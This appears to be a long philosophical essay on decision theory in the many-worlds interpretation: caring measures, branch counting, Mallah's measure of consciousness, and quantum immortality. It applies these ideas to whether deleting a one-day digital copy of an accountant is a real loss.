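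If there is one successor for each result, someone with this policy values signing at (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as not signing. He is indifferent about the form even if the chocolate branch has a weight of 0.999. But the experimenter's method can change the number of successors. Using the second system with five readings produces four successors with chocolate and one with olives. A different system could leave spin-down with a single reading and spread spin-up over three. In all these cases the chocolate has a total weight of 0.8:

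| How the experimenter measures the spin | Successors with chocolate | Successors with olives | Value of signing, caring by weight | Value of signing, caring equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Through a system that divides spin-down into four | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Through a system that divides spin-up into three | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

An agent who cares equally should therefore sign in one of these cases, refuse in another and be indifferent in the third. Under Measurement Neutrality, he should treat all three alike. He can reply that he cares about how many people will be eating olives, not about the colour of a hidden component, and that seems reasonable.

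He can accept most of Deutsch's proof, since he agrees that branches of equal weight deserve equal concern. He also agrees that signing is worth 0.8 when the experimenter uses the system that divides spin-down into four. He objects only when Deutsch carries that value over to the direct measurement. Greaves thinks he is entitled to object, because anyone who insists that the method can't matter has assumed that his policy is wrong.

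In later work Wallace used different axioms. Under one of them, Branching Indifference, Wallace holds that a rational agent won't care whether an operation leaves its future selves in several distinguishable states, provided that it changes none of their rewards. An agent who cares equally about each future self will resist this too, because turning one chocolate-eater into four increases the number of people who get chocolate, even though nobody's reward changes.

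Jake Khawaja, in *Conquering Mount Everett*, argues that a many-worlds believer needs a reason to weight her successors' benefits before she accepts axioms like these. Decision theorists use expected utility because people usually don't know how things will turn out. If she knows what every successor will get, she can add up the benefits and pick the option with the largest total, unless an axiom stops her. The demand for a reason is fair, but she can add up the benefits without weights only if she has a definite number of successors.

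### Whether there is anything to count

Greaves attacks equal care at this point, and her attack doesn't depend on Measurement Neutrality. Branches have no exact number, because decoherence gives them only approximate boundaries. If a physicist divides the state too finely, the parts interfere with one another and no longer behave like separate worlds, and if she divides it too coarsely, she groups together situations that are visibly different. Many levels of detail between these extremes are acceptable, none is best, and they give different counts. A lot of branching is also continuous, because the environment constantly registers the positions of objects and position varies smoothly. The numbers of successors in the table are therefore an idealisation, and an agent who cares equally about each successor has no definite number to work with.

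Wallace raised another difficulty, which is that a later measurement can change the probability of an earlier result. Suppose an experimenter measures one particle, and then measures a second only in the branch where the first was spin-up. If we count one branch per result, the first particle is spin-up in half of the branches after the first measurement, and in two out of three after the second. The probability of the first result has gone from 1/2 to 2/3. Saunders concludes that this naive way of counting isn't a coherent rule for probabilities.

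*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) argues that if probability has any place in the many-worlds interpretation, every branch must be equally probable. If the branches are too numerous and changeable for this rule to yield predictions, then even the statistics of quantum experiments should be unpredictable. Those statistics are predictable, so the paper concludes that the many-worlds assumptions are false. This is a reason to doubt the interpretation, but someone who already accepts it and wants to care equally about her successors still has no branch count to use.

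Saunders (2022) argues in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics* that the fault lies in the method of counting. Each result of a real experiment comes with an enormous number of branches, which differ in details such as the motions of air molecules. On the old method, the number of branches for spin-up depends on how the apparatus behaves after registering spin-up, not on spin-up's weight. An experimenter could turn the device until spin-up's weight fell from 0.2 to a billionth, and the ratio of the counts would stay the same. The spin-up branches would vanish only when the weight reached exactly zero. Saunders argues that a count so insensitive to the quantum state can't be an interpretation of it.

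His alternative borrows from Ludwig Boltzmann, who had to count the microscopic arrangements of a gas in the 1870s. There are infinitely many, so Boltzmann divided the range of possibilities into small cells of equal size and counted the cells. Saunders divides the quantum state into small pieces of equal amplitude and counts those. If each piece has a weight of 1/1000, the chocolate outcome contains 800 pieces and the olive outcome 200. Halving the weight of each piece doubles the counts to 1,600 and 400. The totals depend on an arbitrary choice of size, but apart from rounding the ratio stays the same, and it matches the Born rule.

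If this is the right way to count, equal care and caring by weight no longer conflict. Someone who cares equally about each of the thousand pieces gives 0.8 of her concern to the chocolate. Saunders finds it entirely plausible that before branching, people should care more about outcomes that happen in many branches than about those that happen in few.

An obvious objection is that Saunders has built in the Born rule by choosing pieces of equal amplitude. He grants that the objection has some merit, but replies that amplitude determines how the state branches, which makes it a much better basis for counting than, say, the number of four-leaf clovers in each branch. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) counters that his rule follows neither from his view of probabilities as frequencies nor from the core postulates of quantum mechanics.

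Saunders later saw drawbacks in the 2022 version. It agrees exactly with the Born rule only if branching goes on for ever, so the meaning of quantum probability would depend on the long-term fate of the universe. In *Finite frequentism explains quantum probability* he counts a finite number of pieces at a single moment. If an outcome doesn't divide evenly into these pieces, its probability is a range. With seven equal pieces, an outcome of weight 0.8 contains five whole pieces and part of a sixth, so its probability lies between 5/7 and 6/7. He also tries a rule based on cells of equal volume, which is closer to Boltzmann's own, but it can give the same outcome a probability of 1/3 under one division and 1/2 under another, a kind of contradiction that his equal-amplitude rule avoids.

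Khawaja replies to both Greaves and Saunders. Against Saunders, he argues that decoherence already defines the branches, somewhat vaguely, as the parts of the state that have almost stopped interfering with one another. Pieces of equal amplitude are defined without that test, so it is unclear why anyone should regard them as worlds. He also sees no reason why the number of branches has to change smoothly with the state. The slightest change to a system's state can affect whether it has an exactly definite energy, and physicists see nothing wrong with that property.

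Khawaja argues, against Greaves, that a vague number can still guide people. Nobody can name the grain that turns a few grains of sand into a heap, but some claims about heaps are plainly true. Likewise, each acceptable way of drawing the branches gives a ratio, and a person could let her confidence cover the whole range of ratios. None of these ways makes the ratios follow the weights, so he concludes that people who count branches would still break the Born rule. He deals with Wallace's timing problem by having each observer count when she looks. Someone who looks after the first measurement should be 1/2 confident of spin-up, while someone who keeps her eyes closed until both measurements are over should be 2/3 confident.

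Khawaja has shown that vagueness alone doesn't make counting incoherent, so Greaves's description of equal care as "incoherent" is probably too strong. But her objection still gives a reason to think that counting may not guide decisions. If small changes to the boundaries can alter the ratio dramatically, the acceptable ratios might run from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Knowing that the value of signing lies somewhere in that range wouldn't help the person with the form decide whether it beats 0.5. Counting would help her only if decoherence narrowed the range a good deal, and Khawaja's argument doesn't establish how wide the range is.

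### Accepting the principle as basic

Greaves doesn't think the Deutsch-Wallace proof can force anyone to care about branches in proportion to their weight, because the only good reason she can find to accept its assumption of Measurement Neutrality is that the Born rule implies it. She thinks the proof shows that caring in this way is coherent, and her own case for it relies partly on the lack of good alternatives.

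A person could instead care about each branch in proportion to the square of its weight, rescaled so that the shares sum to one. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, which gives the chocolate branch about 94 per cent of the person's concern. But if a physicist describes the chocolate branch as four branches of weight 0.2, each of the five branches has a square of 0.04, and the chocolate's share drops to 80 per cent. So the advice depends on how the physicist draws the boundaries between branches. A person could also care more about successors who see a larger number on the dial, but then the answer would depend on how someone labelled the results, which violates Physicality. Or a person could rank every option separately, with no general principle. Greaves compares this with ranking ordinary lotteries on a whim, which decision theorists already regard as irrational.

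She is also willing to accept caring by weight as basic, without a deeper argument for it. She follows Papineau, who complained of a double standard. People who believe in a single world let a chance of 0.8 guide their decisions, and nobody asks them to prove that chances ought to matter. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) contrasts Papineau's view with Adlam's objection that ordinary probabilities connect a theory to the particular things we observe in a way that amplitudes in a many-worlds universe do not. The paper tries to answer Adlam by specifying what the probabilities are about and how they enter into inferences from evidence, but it still adds the Born rule as an explicit postulate.

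Greaves supports her fallback by comparing it with self-interest. Someone who believes that identity is a further fact can say that she cares about tomorrow's person because that person is her. A reductionist can say only that tomorrow's person will have her memories and character, through the right causal links. If a critic asks why those links should matter, Greaves answers that self-interest has never been more than concern for someone linked to you in this way. If the critic then asks why anyone should be self-interested, the only reply seems to be that creatures that neglected their later stages tended to die out. This evolutionary reply explains why people care about their futures, but it wouldn't persuade someone who didn't.

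Such a person would be consistent. His successors would fare badly, and he wouldn't mind. Yet his existence would give nobody else a reason to stop seeing the dentist. Greaves says the same about someone who ignores branch weight. His successors will tend to do badly in the heavy branches, but he can consistently not care. This doesn't weaken other people's reasons for caring by weight.

Khawaja thinks the principle is too strange to accept without an argument. Pain in a low-weight branch hurts as much as pain in a high-weight one. If weight is what counts, a person should be willing to cause unbearable pain to millions of low-weight successors to make a few high-weight successors slightly happier. Greaves suggests thinking of a high-weight successor as one that there is more of, though not one that is more real, and Vaidman speaks of a branch's "measure of existence". Khawaja points out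 that, by Vaidman's own account, a particle with a tiny measure of existence behaves exactly like any other. The phrase therefore gives no independent reason to care less about what happens to something with a small measure.

Greaves could object to the "millions", since she denies that branches have a number, but the case works with one branch on each side. Suppose an action brings agony, with a utility of −500, in a branch of weight 0.001, and a mild pleasure worth 1 in the rest. Its value is 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499, so someone who cares by weight should go ahead. People who believe in a single world accept similar odds whenever they drive somewhere for a nice lunch. They will probably all get home safely, whereas in a many-worlds universe somebody certainly ends up in agony. Anyone who thinks this certainty should change the decision has a reason to reject the caring measure. Greaves would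 answer that refusing to act gives one low-weight successor more influence over the decision than its weight warrants. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

### What the accountant can take from this

Greaves takes her reason for caring about all one's successors from Parfit, not from quantum mechanics, so it also applies to the accountant at 7:59. If the employer offers to improve the original's evening by giving the copy a more tedious tax return, the accountant can't justify accepting by saying that the tedium will be someone else's, because the copy will be its successor as much as the original will.

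It is less clear how the accountant should divide its concern. Caring by weight doesn't help if both successors are in the same branch, because the branch's weight doesn't favour either of them. Equal care is the natural alternative, and Greaves's main objection to it doesn't seem to apply here, because the employer can count the minds from a list of running programs. Suppose the employer plans to make four copies, leaving five minds, and to give four of the minds pleasant work and the fifth miserable work. If the utilities are 1 and 0, equal care values the plan at 0.8. Khawaja's point that every successor can suffer equally also looks stronger for copies, because copies in the same branch don't differ in weight.

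But the timing problem carries over. If the employer duplicates the copy at noon, copies are half of the accountant's successors at 11 a.m. and two-thirds of them at 1 p.m. This change is less of a problem if the shares are degrees of concern than if they are probabilities, because the accountant can care equally about every successor that exists at a given hour and add up the hours. But then a successor with forty years ahead of it affects the total far more than one with ten hours, so someone who cares equally about successors has to decide whether he means to weight them by how long they will live.

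None of this settles how the copy should feel about being deleted. At 3 p.m. it still has three hours of successors, and it should care about them as anyone cares about the rest of their afternoon. At 6 p.m. it has no successors, unless the deletion somehow fails. The original doesn't count as one because it is the copy's sibling. A caring measure divides concern among successors, so when there are none, it assigns no value to the copy's ending, not even a low one.

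In decision theory, how bad an ending is belongs with the agent's utilities. Deutsch and Wallace's axioms fix how much an agent should care about each branch, but they leave her free to like or dislike what happens there. If the accountant is deciding at 7:59 whether to agree to the copying, it can use a caring measure to combine the value of the copy's day with the value of the original's. But it first has to assign a utility to a life that stops at 6 p.m., and it can't get that utility from the measure.

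## Compare the weight of a quantum branch with that of a digital copy

According to argument B, the copy's ending deserves little concern because a copy with ten hours to run is like a branch of very low weight. Greaves's caring measure can't test that comparison because its shares of concern always add up to one, however many minds there are. To test the comparison, we need a way to add up lives across branches and copies.

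### Dividing a total and adding to it

Vaidman calls a branch's weight its measure of existence. In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014), he writes that only a further split can change it, by dividing it among the new branches without changing the total. Carroll describes branching similarly in Lit Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, an extract from his 2019 book *Something Deeply Hidden*. He prefers to say that branching cuts the existing universe into thinner slices, and thinks it is misleading to say that it creates a new copy.

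Copying a file adds a copy without dividing the original's measure. Vaidman (2016), in *All is Ψ*, imagines visitors with advanced technology who add two exact copies of the Earth to the solar system overnight. In the morning, nobody knows whether they are on the original. Vaidman says that one planet can't exist more than another, so each has a measure of 1. The total measure therefore rises from 1 to 3.

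Branches and copies also differ in how their energy adds up. Carroll points out that energy is conserved under branching only if each branch's energy is multiplied by the branch's weight. Suppose the accountant's computer draws 100 watts and a measurement splits its branch into two, each with half the original weight. Each new branch contains a 100-watt computer, but the weighted total is still 100 watts. When the employer starts a copy on a second computer, the two machines draw 200 watts in the same branch, and the employer pays for both.

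Vaidman's definitions don't cover several copies of a person in the same world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he defines his measure of existence as the sum of the measures of all the worlds he exists in, and he assumes that no world contains more than one version of him. That assumption would be false if an employer used software to run copies of him in the same world.

### Mallah's measure of consciousness

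Jacques Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, gives a rule that handles both branching and copying. His target is quantum immortality, but the rule doesn't depend on that dispute. He uses "measure" for the amount of conscious experience of a given kind, and calculates it like this:

measure of seeing an outcome = k × Σᵢ (wᵢ × nᵢ)

Here i runs over the branches in which someone sees the outcome, wᵢ is the weight of branch i, and nᵢ is the number of distinct observers in that branch who see it. The constant k only fixes the units, so we can set it to 1. Observers are distinct if they are separate in the ordinary way, like two people in two chairs.

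Suppose a quantum device shows A with weight 0.2 and B with weight 0.8, and the employer makes two copies of the accountant only if it shows A. Three minds then see A and one sees B, so A has a measure of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and B has a measure of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Copying raises the total measure from 1 to 1.4. Mallah calls an outcome's share of the total its effective probability. For A this is 0.6/1.4, or about 43 per cent, although the A branch still has a weight of 0.2.

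When lives differ in length, Mallah also multiplies by how long each mind is conscious. He means subjective time, so a copy running ten times as fast would have a hundred hours of experience in a ten-hour shift.

He then turns these amounts into a guide to decisions:

U = Σᵢ Σₚ (mᵢₚ × qᵢₚ)

U is the total value of a choice to the person making it. Again i labels the branches, while p labels the people and anything else the decider cares about in each branch. mᵢₚ is the measure of consciousness of person p in branch i, which depends on the choice. qᵢₚ is the value the decider places on each unit of that measure, and reflects the person's quality of life. If these quantities change over time, the decider also adds them up over time.

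Mallah doesn't think reason forces anyone to use this formula, but he thinks most people would accept it because they want as much good as possible for as many people as possible. To test whether someone wants more measure, he asks whether they would rather relive exactly the same moments or die. His *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) compares a fall in measure to a fall in the number of people.

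One could object that each branch contains a whole person, so a split into two branches should count as two people. Mallah answers that an ordinary spin measurement would then clone the person who performs it. The observer who sees spin-up would count as much as the original person, and the one who sees spin-down would be an extra person.

He draws two consequences from this. First, people should expect to find themselves very old, because if a person doubled once a day, there would be more of that person on the last day of life than on all the earlier days put together. Second, measuring spins would be as good a way of creating human life as having babies, and not doing it would be a terrible waste. Carroll imagines a machine that does this by measuring the spin of one electron after another. Twenty measurements would produce about a million universes, and a utilitarian who gave each its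 full value would have to regard switching on the machine as a magnificent deed, even though nobody's life had changed. Carroll avoids this conclusion by multiplying the utility in each branch by the branch's weight.

Someone committed to counting branches could accept both consequences, although the number of branches is too indefinite to say how many people a measurement would add. For digital minds, the cloning conclusion is correct, because the employer has made a second accountant and can make a third by buying another computer.

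### Ten thousand days

Suppose the mind at 7:59 has 10,000 days ahead of it, or about 27 years. Let its branch have a weight of 1 and each day have a value of 1, and round the copy's ten hours up to a full day. Mallah's formula then gives these totals:

| What happens | Calculation | Weighted days |
|---|---|---|
| The mind lives on without branching or copying | 1 × 10,000 | 10,000 |
| It branches harmlessly into two equal branches | 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 | 10,000 |
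| It branches, and dies at once in a branch of weight 0.5 | 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 0 | 5,000 |
| The employer copies it and deletes the copy after a day | 1 × 10,000 + 1 × 1 | 10,001 |
| The employer copies it and lets both run | 1 × 10,000 + 1 × 10,000 | 20,000 |

Branching alone cannot raise the total above 10,000, and a death in any branch lowers it. Copying raises the total, even if the copy lasts only a day.

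Whether the deletion counts as a loss depends on the alternative. Making the copy and then deleting it is a gain of 1 day compared with never making it, but a loss of 9,999 days compared with letting it run. At the end of its day, the copy loses all the time it would have had ahead. Someone facing a branching that is fatal at weight 0.5 loses only half of what was ahead, because a successor still has the other half.

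Comparing with never copying makes sense when someone is deciding whether to make a copy that will last only a day. If the day is pleasant, the formula favours making the copy. At 6 p.m. the copy already exists, and the employer has to choose between deleting it and letting it run. The right comparison is then between deletion and the copy's continued life, provided that the employer could let it continue.

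Often the employer will need the computer for something else. Suppose it has room for only one extra mind, and the employer can either keep today's copy for 10,000 days or start a new one every morning and delete it every night. Both plans give 20,000 weighted days, including the original's. If the days are equally good, Mallah's formula gives both plans the same value. The employer can then truthfully say that deleting today's copy makes the world no worse, because tomorrow's will replace it. But tomorrow's copy will not be a successor of today's, and today's copy still loses the other 9,999 days it could have had.

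To see what the copy loses, we have to compare its deletion with its own continued life. Mallah quotes a similar comparison from Papineau, who argued that if an outcome is valuable because it contains one's future experiences, an alternative without them must be worth less. Carroll adds that people who are still alive can object to losing their future, even though they won't be around to mind afterwards. Much of what they care about now depends on what they expect to do later. A copy that hopes to learn the cello has the same kind of reason to object before it is deleted.

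The table also helps assess the claim that a short life is like a low weight. A branch of weight 1/10,000 in which someone lives for 10,000 days contributes one weighted day, the same as the copy. Argument B is right if it only means that the copy's life makes up a small part of the total. But unlike the copy, the person in the low-weight branch gets a full life. The copy's life is short because the employer ends it, so its shortness can't show that ending it hardly matters, any more than a murder victim's short life can show that the murder hardly mattered.

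### Less of a person, or a less real one

Someone could still argue that a digital copy counts for less than the original, just as a low-weight quantum branch counts for less than a high-weight one, but they would have to explain what there is less of in the copy's case.

Vaidman introduced the measure of existence in *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron* (1998), where he imagines a neutron that can think. A beam splitter, which sends part of a particle's quantum state one way and part the other, divides the neutron's world in two. The two neutrons may have very different measures without either noticing. Vaidman allows that there is in some sense "more" of one world than the other, but he won't call either more real.

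Greaves makes the same distinction, because she thinks that being real is all or nothing. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* describes Vaidman's measure as the amount of reality a branch occupies. This makes it easier to think that people in low-weight branches are only partly real, which would be a mistake on either Vaidman's view or Greaves's.

Vaidman does describe one way a low measure could matter to someone who already has it. He imagines a "superman" who can make whole worlds interfere and who offers him a bet at even odds. The superman wins if a neutron reaches a particular detector, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening under the Born rule. Normally Vaidman should accept, since he would win nine times out of ten. But if his world has a very small measure compared with another the superman can reach, the superman could use that other world to cancel the result on which Vaidman wins.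 If Vaidman's world has nearly all the measure, the superman can hardly change the odds.

The copy and the original are in the same branch and have the same weight, so the superman would have no more power over one than over the other.

The employer could give the copy a low weight by letting a quantum device decide whether to make it. If the device triggers the copying only in a branch of weight 0.001, the mind at 7:59 should count the copy's day as 0.001 of a day. But once the copy exists, the original beside it also has a weight of 0.001. Under Greaves's principle, the copy should also weigh its own successors relative to its present weight. Everyone now alive is already in a low-weight branch after many earlier divisions, so if a low weight were enough to make the end of a mind trivial, every death would be trivial.

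### Whether identical runs make twice the experience

The total of 20,000 rests on the assumption that a second mind adds a second lot of experience. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether this is true when two brains are in exactly the same state. He calls one view Duplication, which holds that there are two experiences that feel the same, and the opposing view Unification, which holds that there is one experience, produced by both brains.

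Bostrom defends Duplication partly on ethical grounds. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible human brain state probably exists somewhere already, so nobody could ever cause any pain. He also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, a few deceived observers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin, while vastly more correctly measure 2.7. A scientist who reads 2.7 can trust the reading because it is more common. If identical experiences counted only once, the two readings would be equally common.

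The one explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found in print came from Zuboff, who imagined swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. No single swap seems to move you to the other side, yet your brain ends up there, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about which person is where. At every stage there are still two brains, each with its own experience.

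One objection to the ethical argument is that a view can be true even if its consequences are unwelcome. In a 2008 mailing-list exchange, a contributor who signed as Bruno called the argument wishful thinking, and suggested that ethics still matters because some histories are rarer than others, even if every experience occurs. But if it matters how common an experience is, repeats must count for something, which is most of what Bostrom is arguing for.

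Suppose Unification is true anyway. If the employer ran the original and the copy in identical virtual worlds, on computers that never made an error, the two could have the same experiences for 10,000 days. The total would then be 10,000 days of experience, and deleting either the original or the copy would remove none of it. The accountant's copy matches the original only until it opens the tax return. From then on it has experiences that the original doesn't have, and Unification gives no reason to leave them out of the total.

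Deleting the copy before it opened the tax return wouldn't make much difference either. Under Unification, nothing would have been lost so far, but the copy's later days would still have differed from the original's. The copy could reply that in an infinite universe some other mind will have exactly those days. Any killer could say the same about their victim, and this kind of result led Bostrom to reject Unification.

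Bostrom also describes a case closer to a digital version of low weight. Each part of a computer gives the right output only with a certain probability, and on one run they all happen to do so. If the parts are very reliable, the computer runs the program and there is an experience, but if their outputs are completely random, it has only imitated the program by luck. Bostrom sees no plausible cut-off between these extremes, so he concludes that the quantity of experience varies smoothly. On this view, a machine could produce 0.85 of a mind, and its experience would feel the same as that of a whole one.

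An accountant running on such unreliable hardware might be right to say that there was less of it. But the fraction depends on how reliable the parts are, not on when the copy is deleted. On a good server, the copy counts for almost exactly one mind. Even a copy that counted for 0.3 of a mind would lose its whole future if it were deleted, with each lost day counting for 0.3 of a day.

### A world no poorer than before

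The copy has a better argument if it compares the world before and after its day instead of comparing itself to a low-weight branch. There was one accountant with decades ahead of it at 7 a.m., and there is still one at 7 p.m. In between, a second one had a day that it mostly enjoyed, so the world is no worse than it was before the employer made the copy. A fatal branching, by contrast, leaves less life ahead than there was at the start.

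Mallah's view of identity gives this some support. He thinks identity over time is not fundamental, and says someone wouldn't need to fear vanishing if another copy appeared elsewhere at the same moment, as in *Star Trek*'s transporter. The employer also adds one mind and removes one, but ten hours apart. However, the person who steps out of a transporter remembers stepping in, whereas the original remembers nothing of the copy's day, so it can't take over from the copy in the same way.

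Even someone who cares only about the total has a reason to object to the deletion. Deleting the copy at 6 p.m. leaves the total no lower than it was that morning, but if the copy could have carried on without displacing anyone, the deletion gives up 9,999 good days.

The before-and-after comparison also applies to people who were never copied. Suppose a hermit lives happily for thirty years until someone murders him. The world is no worse than it was before he was born, and it has contained thirty good years that it would otherwise have lacked. That might be a reason to be glad he was born, but it doesn't excuse the murder.

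There is one real difference between the hermit's death and the copy's deletion. The hermit's character and skills die with him, while the original still has nearly everything that made the copy who it was. An employer could fairly use this to answer a critic who said that making one-day copies uses up something irreplaceable, but it would be a weaker answer to a copy that had spent the afternoon looking forward to the cello.

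## Test the claim that one should expect to survive in some branch

Argument C concludes that the copy should expect to go on living. It depends on C2, the premise that an agent with several futures, some of which end, should expect to find itself in one that goes on. C2 comes from a thought experiment about a person and a quantum measurement, so it has to hold for people before anyone can extend it to software. Many prominent defenders of the many-worlds interpretation think it fails even for people.

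### From Squires to David Lewis

In the thought experiment, a device measures a particle whose state gives two outcomes equal weight. One outcome leaves the observer unharmed, and the other ends the observer's life instantly. If quantum states collapse, the observer has a 50 per cent chance of dying. If they don't, both outcomes occur:

√(1/2) × (first outcome, observer alive) + √(1/2) × (second outcome, observer dead)

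Only the first part contains an observer who can learn the result. Believers in quantum immortality conclude that the observer should be certain of surviving, however often the measurement takes place.

The physicist Euan Squires published this reasoning in 1986. Ćirković, in *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?*, credits Squires with writing about it first and names several people who reached it independently, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the physicist Dieter Zeh. According to Mallah, Everett privately believed something similar long before, perhaps as early as 1957, but Everett's biographer Peter Byrne doubts this.

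The idea attracted little attention until the physicist Max Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, presented it as a test. He could think of no other experiment that would distinguish the many-worlds interpretation from collapse theories with the technology of the time. Under collapse, an observer has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten such measurements. If she survived, Tegmark argued, she could reject collapse with about 99.9 per cent confidence. But she could never convince her colleagues, because in almost all the final branches they would have seen her die.

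In 2000 the philosopher Peter Lewis turned this prediction into a problem about decisions. He imagined an invitation to spend an hour in the box with Schrödinger's cat, where an atom had a 50 per cent chance of decaying, which would kill whoever was inside. Anyone who declined would risk a nasty but not life-threatening punishment. Many-worlds theorists tell people to consider what will happen to their successors. Someone who gets into the box has successors only in branches where the atom doesn't decay, and all of them are unharmed, so the theory seems to recommend getting in, which Peter Lewis considered absurd.

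David Lewis accepted the reasoning. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* quotes an April 2001 letter in which he traced his view to about 1960. He had read a magazine story about a company that claimed to sell travel by matter transmitter but really duplicated its passengers and killed the originals. Lewis thought this was not very wicked if the killing was quick, because he thought a passenger should look forward to arriving. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote. "Who needs two?" The letter refers to the pages where he had argued that the desire that counts in fission is the weak one, "let at least one of us survive".

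In a lecture two months later, published in 2004, he applied this view to quantum mechanics. He argued that there is no experience of being dead, so the cat shouldn't expect one. It should instead divide its expectations among the branches in which it lives.

Lewis found this conclusion frightening. An unlikely event that only just saves someone's life usually has far more weight than one that leaves her in perfect health, so after many dangers, most of the surviving weight would belong to people in a terrible state. Bruce's *Schrödinger's Rabbits* (2004) quotes Lewis's warning to expect "cumulative deterioration that stops just short of death". Lewis compared this fate to that of the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who grow ever more decrepit but can't die. He thought it was a reason to hope, but not to believe, that the many-worlds interpretation was false. Tappenden still takes the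 warning seriously in *A Set-Theoretic Metaphysics for Wavefunction* (2023), calling the prospect a challenge that people may have to face.

### Tegmark's three conditions

After magazines wrote about the thought experiment, Tegmark received many letters about it and posted a note limiting its scope. He thought it needed to meet three conditions:

1. The trigger must be a quantum event, so that the observer really has both futures.
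2. The observer must die, or at least lose consciousness, too quickly to become aware of the outcome.
3. The fatal outcome must be virtually certain to kill, not just injure.

If the first condition isn't met, the observer's future might not divide at all. A deterministic trigger that was going to kill her would do so in practically every branch. Bruce thinks many ordinary random processes meet the condition, because chaotic systems, such as the tumbling balls in a lottery machine, quickly magnify tiny quantum differences. Vaidman is more cautious, writing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that how often splitting happens outside the laboratory is a complex question, and that not every situation leads to many worlds of substantial measure.

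The second condition excludes a successor who knows she is about to die. Bruce doubts that keeping her ignorant is enough. He says he would be terrified if the branches had already separated and he were going to learn the result in a few minutes. He would probably be in a doomed branch, and the survival of people very like him in other branches wouldn't save him.

The third condition matters even to someone who counts only survivors. Suppose the harmless outcome has a weight of one in 100 million, and 1 per cent of the remaining weight belongs to branches where the observer is injured but lives. By Bruce's arithmetic, injured survivors then outweigh unharmed ones by about a million to one. Someone who drops the fatal branches and renormalises should therefore expect to be injured.

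Tegmark said that most accidents and common causes of death don't meet all three conditions, and he didn't think his argument made anyone immortal. Awareness usually fades by degrees, so a person can have successors who are less and less aware until no awareness is left. Wallace similarly said that consciousness depends on large groups of neurons, so it can dwindle as fewer of them work. Deutsch answered Lewis's warning differently. He expected that in most branches where he lived to a great age, medicine would have advanced and he would be reasonably healthy.

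Mallah thinks Tegmark's appeal to fading misses the point, because what happens to awareness in one branch has no effect on the others. While a person fades in some branches, she still has fully conscious successors in others. If it were right to ignore branches where she is dead, only those conscious successors would eventually be left to expect. So if Tegmark's reasoning works for sudden deaths, it seems to work for gradual ones too.

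### Papineau's two premises

Papineau, in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat* (2003), traced Peter Lewis's result to a choice between two premises about which outcomes count:

- (I) People should judge a choice by the probabilities of good and bad results for their successors.
- (II) People should judge a choice by the probabilities of good and bad outcomes, whether or not they have successors to experience them.

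When every branch contains a successor, the two premises give the same advice. To see how they differ over the box, suppose surviving unharmed has a value of 0, death a value of −100, and refusing the invitation a value of −10 because of the punishment. Premise II counts both branches:

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−100) = −50

This is worse than −10, so the person should refuse. Premise I leaves out the branch with no successor and renormalises, which raises the weight of the surviving branch from 0.5 to 1:

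1 × 0 = 0

This is better than −10, so the person should get in. Changing the weights makes the difference more striking:

| Weight of the fatal branch | Value of getting in, counting all branches | Value of getting in, counting only survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −5 (accept) | 0 (accept) |
| 0.5 | −50 (refuse) | 0 (accept) |
| 0.999 | −99.9 (refuse) | 0 (accept) |

Under premise II, the person should refuse whenever the fatal branch has a weight above 0.1, whereas under premise I they should accept as long as some surviving branch has nonzero weight.

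Premise II leads to the same choices as ordinary thinking about a single world, so Papineau considered three possible reasons to prefer premise I.

The first argument is that only experiences have value, so a branch in which the person experiences nothing should be left out of the calculation. Besides his example of the garden, Papineau answers that a future without one's experiences is still worth less than one with good experiences in it. Calling death neutral doesn't change the result. If death is worth 0, a life worth living must be worth more than 0. Adding 100 to all three values makes survival worth 100, death 0 and refusal 90. At even weights, getting into the box is then worth 50, which is still less than the 90 for refusing. Papineau adds that if deaths didn't count, people who believed in a single world could ignore them too, since they would face a 50 per cent chance of emerging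 safely and a 50 per cent chance of something that didn't matter.

The second reason concerns probability. Peter Lewis held that probabilities are relative to an observer, so someone who has successors in only some outcomes should rescale the probabilities of those outcomes to sum to one. Papineau calls this premature renormalisation. In his view, a person's degrees of belief should match the objective probabilities in her own branch when she decides, when survival has a probability of 50 per cent. A survivor can later be certain that she survived, because she is then in the branch where it happened, but this doesn't justify anyone being certain beforehand.

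The third reason is that there might be too few worlds. Some philosophers have suggested that the quantum state divides into recognisable branches only because minds experience it that way. If so, a future with no minds in it wouldn't be a branch, and the two premises would agree because there would be no fatal branch to count. Papineau grants that this would be a reason to get in the box. But Peter Lewis meant his argument to cover theories in which branches form without minds, and most many-worlds theorists now think decoherence produces the branches. Other people's minds could also make the fatal future a branch. Papineau notes that the theory would then, oddly, still imply that there was no danger in an action likely to destroy all sentient life.

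Greaves's caring measure doesn't decide between the two premises. If the only successors are the ones who survive the box, they get all of the person's concern, which resembles premise I. But the person is choosing between getting in, which leaves successors with half the weight, and refusing, which leaves successors with all of it. A rule for dividing concern among successors doesn't determine how bad it is to have fewer of them. Premise II addresses this by giving the fatal branch a value.

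### Whether the survivors gain any weight

Tappenden answered Papineau in 2004, arguing in a passage Mallah quotes that people's reasons for following branch weights when nobody's life is at stake don't show that they should follow them when someone's life is. Ćirković agrees with Tappenden. He describes Papineau's approach as giving the dead state a negative value, and calls the approach rather ad hoc.

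Tappenden is right that we can't use ordinary bets to decide between premises I and II, because the premises differ only when some branches contain no successor. But this is no more a reason to accept premise I than premise II.

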